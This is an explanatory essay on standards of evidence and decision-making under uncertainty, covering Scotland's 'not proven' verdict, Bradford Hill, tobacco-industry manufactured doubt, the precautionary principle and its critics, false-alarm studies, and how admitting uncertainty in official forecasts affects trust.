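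If that is right, the "not proven" verdict protected people from conviction on weak evidence. Its critics thought that jurors used it as a compromise to avoid a hard decision, which would let guilty people go free. The mock trials can't settle this, because the filmed cases were fictional and there was no true answer to check the verdicts against. The researchers had also deliberately made the evidence finely balanced. In real Scottish courts in 2017–18, only 17% of acquittals were "not proven". Lorimer reports in *Mock jury research should not be the basis for reform* that the law reform group JUSTICE Scotland thought the findings were too weak to justify changing the system.

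Jurors who chose "not proven" usually said that the evidence fell short or that they couldn't choose between two accounts. Those who chose "not guilty" instead tended to think that the accused was innocent or that a witness had lied. The two verdicts therefore conveyed different things, but not reliably. Some jurors wrongly thought that the prosecution could retry someone after "not proven" but not after "not guilty".

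The Scottish Parliament abolished the not proven verdict for new trials from 1 January 2026 through the *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025*, which it passed on 17 September 2025. In the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*, the justice secretary, Angela Constance, gives these reasons: people widely misunderstood the verdict, it denied closure to those who had reported crimes, and it could leave the accused with a lingering stigma. Unlike a private note that a claim is unknown, a public verdict suggesting that someone is probably guilty can stigmatise them for life.

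The Act also raised the majority needed for a conviction from 8 of the 15 jurors to 10. This should at least partly offset any rise in convictions, but the mock juries did not test a two-thirds rule, so the combined effect is hard to predict. Days before the change, the Law Society of Scotland said in *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* that it still had significant concerns.

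### Bradford Hill on evidence and action

A jury has to convict or acquit, but health officials can choose among many responses to the same evidence. In a speech in January 1965, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill discussed how they should choose. In 1950, he and Richard Doll had published one of the first large studies linking smoking with lung cancer.

Most of the speech, which Hill (1965) published as *The Environment and Disease*, is about when an association between two things shows that one causes the other. He lists nine considerations, such as how strong the association is, whether different kinds of study agree, and whether the risk rises with the dose. None of them is indispensable or conclusive. In one of his examples, 16 of about 1,000 workers and pensioners of a nickel refinery in South Wales died of lung cancer between 1929 and 1938, when one death would have been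 expected at national rates. Another 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when even one such death would have been unusual. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, but Hill doubted that anyone would hesitate to call the refinery a grave hazard.

Hill says that scientists should judge evidence on its merits, regardless of what depends on the answer, but that deciding whether to act requires "differential standards" of evidence. Relatively slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, because a mistaken restriction would do little harm. Fair evidence might justify replacing an industrial oil that probably causes cancer. Officials would need very strong evidence before making people burn a fuel they dislike, or give up cigarettes or fatty food. Phillips and Goodman (2004) complain in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* that later researchers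 turned his nine considerations into a checklist and ignored this advice about weighing costs and benefits.

He ends by noting that all scientific work is incomplete and that later work may overturn it. This does not entitle anyone to ignore what they already know, or to "postpone the action that it appears to demand". But weak evidence for a small hazard may not demand any action.

### Tobacco and manufactured doubt

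By the time Hill spoke, the evidence on smoking was very strong. Among British doctors, lung cancer killed 0.07 per 1,000 non-smokers each year and 2.27 per 1,000 of those who smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, 32 times the rate. An American government committee had counted 36 studies that found the link. Tobacco companies had nevertheless spent more than a decade telling the public that the link was unproven.

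In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the research for his employer and wrote that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. On 4 January 1954 Reynolds and other American companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. In it they said there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer and promised money for more research.

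In the late 1950s, the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that smoking might not cause lung cancer, and that a gene might instead make people more likely both to smoke and to get the disease. Fisher was a paid consultant to the tobacco industry, but his argument deserved an answer, and Jerome Cornfield and colleagues gave one in 1959. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that only people with the gene get lung cancer. If smokers get the disease nine times as often as non-smokers, the gene must be nine times as common among smokers. So if 10% of non-smokers have it, 90% of smokers must have it. If some people without the gene also get lung cancer, the gene must be more than nine times as common among smokers. Nobody had found such a gene, and Hill argued that a factor so closely tied to smoking should be easy to detect.

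In January 1964 the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, published a report concluding that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Five years later, an internal document at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson stated that "doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. Lawsuits later made millions of internal tobacco industry documents public. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the major American tobacco companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking.

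Other industries copied the method. In the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, Lisa Bero describes how tobacco companies disputed the evidence on second-hand smoke. In the same report, David Michaels and Celeste Monforton describe how producers of the metal beryllium hired consultants to challenge evidence that legal exposure levels caused lung disease.

The demand for proof was effective because critics can nearly always find something that is still unproved. It also changed the question from whether cigarettes might cause cancer to whether they had been proved to, although a smoker in 1954 deciding whether to quit needed only a good enough reason to think that they might. One way to tell useful doubt from manufactured doubt is to ask what evidence would remove it. Fisher's suggestion had implications that others could check, whereas a company that says only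 "there is no proof" can keep saying it whatever the next study finds.

### The precautionary principle

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in June 1992, says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" shall not be a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation. People usually call this the precautionary principle, although the Declaration refers to a "precautionary approach".

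Principle 15 rules out one excuse for doing nothing but does not specify how much evidence is enough. A government can accept it and still reject a measure because the threat is too unlikely or the cost too high. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists issued in 1998, goes further. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens harm, even if the science has not fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

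The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions like this one forbid every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. For example, the principle forbids genetically modified crops because they might damage ecosystems, but it also forbids banning them because a ban might leave some people without enough food. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some dangers, typically those that are new or easy to picture. He accepts weak versions such as Principle 15.

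One reply is to state how serious a harm must be, and how good the evidence for it, before the principle applies. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), adds that the harms a precaution might cause must be judged by the same standard as the harm it is meant to prevent. Suppose the rule is to prevent any catastrophe for which scientists can describe a credible mechanism. This rule supports cutting greenhouse gas emissions. It would forbid doing so by closing every power station tomorrow, because that could also be catastrophic, but it would allow a gradually rising carbon tax. The rule no longer forbids every option, though it provides no way to choose if every option carries a credible risk of catastrophe.

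Stephen Gardiner (2006) limits the principle in a different way. He would choose the option with the best worst case only when nobody has reliable probabilities, the other options could end in disaster, and people care little about what they might gain by taking the risk. These conditions exclude everyday decisions, such as whether to prescribe an antibiotic. But many environmental decisions will also fail at least one of them, and regulators will then have to compare costs and probabilities in the usual way.

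Sometimes an option between banning a substance and leaving it alone reduces the risks of both. In the 1970s American regulators considered banning nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham, because they can form substances that cause cancer. But nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal kind of food poisoning. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, explain that the regulators instead lowered the permitted level and required producers to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the harmful reaction. The amount of nitrite left in cured meat eventually fell by about four-fifths, and the meat was still protected against botulism.

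### How often precaution is a false alarm

Critics of the principle also say that it leads governments to regulate many harmless things. Hansen and Tickner tested this for the European Environment Agency by collecting 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They accepted a case only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. Their list of cases divides up as follows:

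| Verdict on the alleged false alarm | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| No government acted on the alarm | 11 |
| The critics considered only some of the risks | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| A false alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, a long delay in approving radiation to preserve food, a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned, and a mass vaccination against swine flu.

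The American flu vaccination programme of 1976 shows the harm that acting on a false alarm can do. In January of that year, twelve soldiers at an American army base fell ill with a flu virus that resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford, saying that he preferred to "gamble on the side of caution", asked for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came. About 40 million people had the vaccine, and the programme stopped after reports of a rare nerve disease. The disease affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others.

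Hansen and Tickner think the decision may still have been reasonable, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, which would have kept the option of vaccinating without taking an irreversible step. Officials rejected this plan because they thought distributing the vaccine would take too long once people began to fall ill.

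The review counts four false alarms and concludes that they are "few and far between". The count is weaker support for this than it seems, because another 32 cases are unresolved, and counting them as "not false alarms" treats an unknown claim as false. If all 32 turned out to be harmless and a government had acted in each case, the total would be 36.

The figure of 4 in 88 is also not the error rate of precautionary regulation, because the cases came mostly from critics' books and articles, not from a random sample of regulations. Critics would have left out many successful precautions and may have missed false alarms that nobody complained about. The definition also excludes alarms that did harm without any regulation. For example, the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism counts as an "unregulated alarm", although it led British parents to refuse the vaccine.

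Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objects that an earlier version of the study classed some highly uncertain risks as "real", for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they publish the full list. The study shows that many confident claims of a false alarm were premature or wrong, but it can't show how often precaution is a mistake.

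### Officials who sound too certain

Officials can also hide uncertainty by giving a forecast as a single number. *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2011) discusses a forecast about President Barack Obama's health care reform. In March 2010 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed American laws, told Congress that the reform would reduce government deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Its 25-page letter gave no range for this figure, and newspapers reported it as a fact.

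The projected saving was the difference between much larger sums. The new insurance coverage alone would cost an estimated $940 billion, so if that cost had been 15% higher and nothing else had changed, the whole saving would have disappeared. For the following decade, the same office gave only a "broad range", saying that an exact forecast would not be meaningful. Manski points out that the first ten years were uncertain too. People might change their insurance, and doctors their methods, soon after the law passed.

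Manski thinks forecasters give a single number instead of a range because their audience rewards it. In a story he admits may be invented, an economist gives President Lyndon Johnson a range, and Johnson replies, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Manski answers that most people can use probabilities sensibly, and he sees no reason to think policymakers are worse at it. He grants that the Congressional Budget Office has a good reputation for impartiality, which may be a reason to leave its methods alone. But he worries that it will lose that reputation if somebody exposes how fragile its numbers are.

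Officials seem to lose little trust by admitting uncertainty, at least if they do it with numbers. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read about facts such as the unemployment rate. Some read a single figure, and others also read a range or a verbal warning that the true figure could be higher or lower. A range made people see the figure as less certain but reduced their trust in it and its source only slightly, if at all. Verbal warnings reduced trust more, perhaps because they didn't indicate how far off the figure might be.

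These experiments measured trust before anyone could learn whether a figure was wrong. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022) had people read a COVID-19 vaccine announcement that sounded either certain or uncertain, then told them that the vaccine was less effective than expected. Trust fell more among those who had read the certain version. This supports Manski's worry, although a single online experiment can't show how an institution's reputation changes over years.
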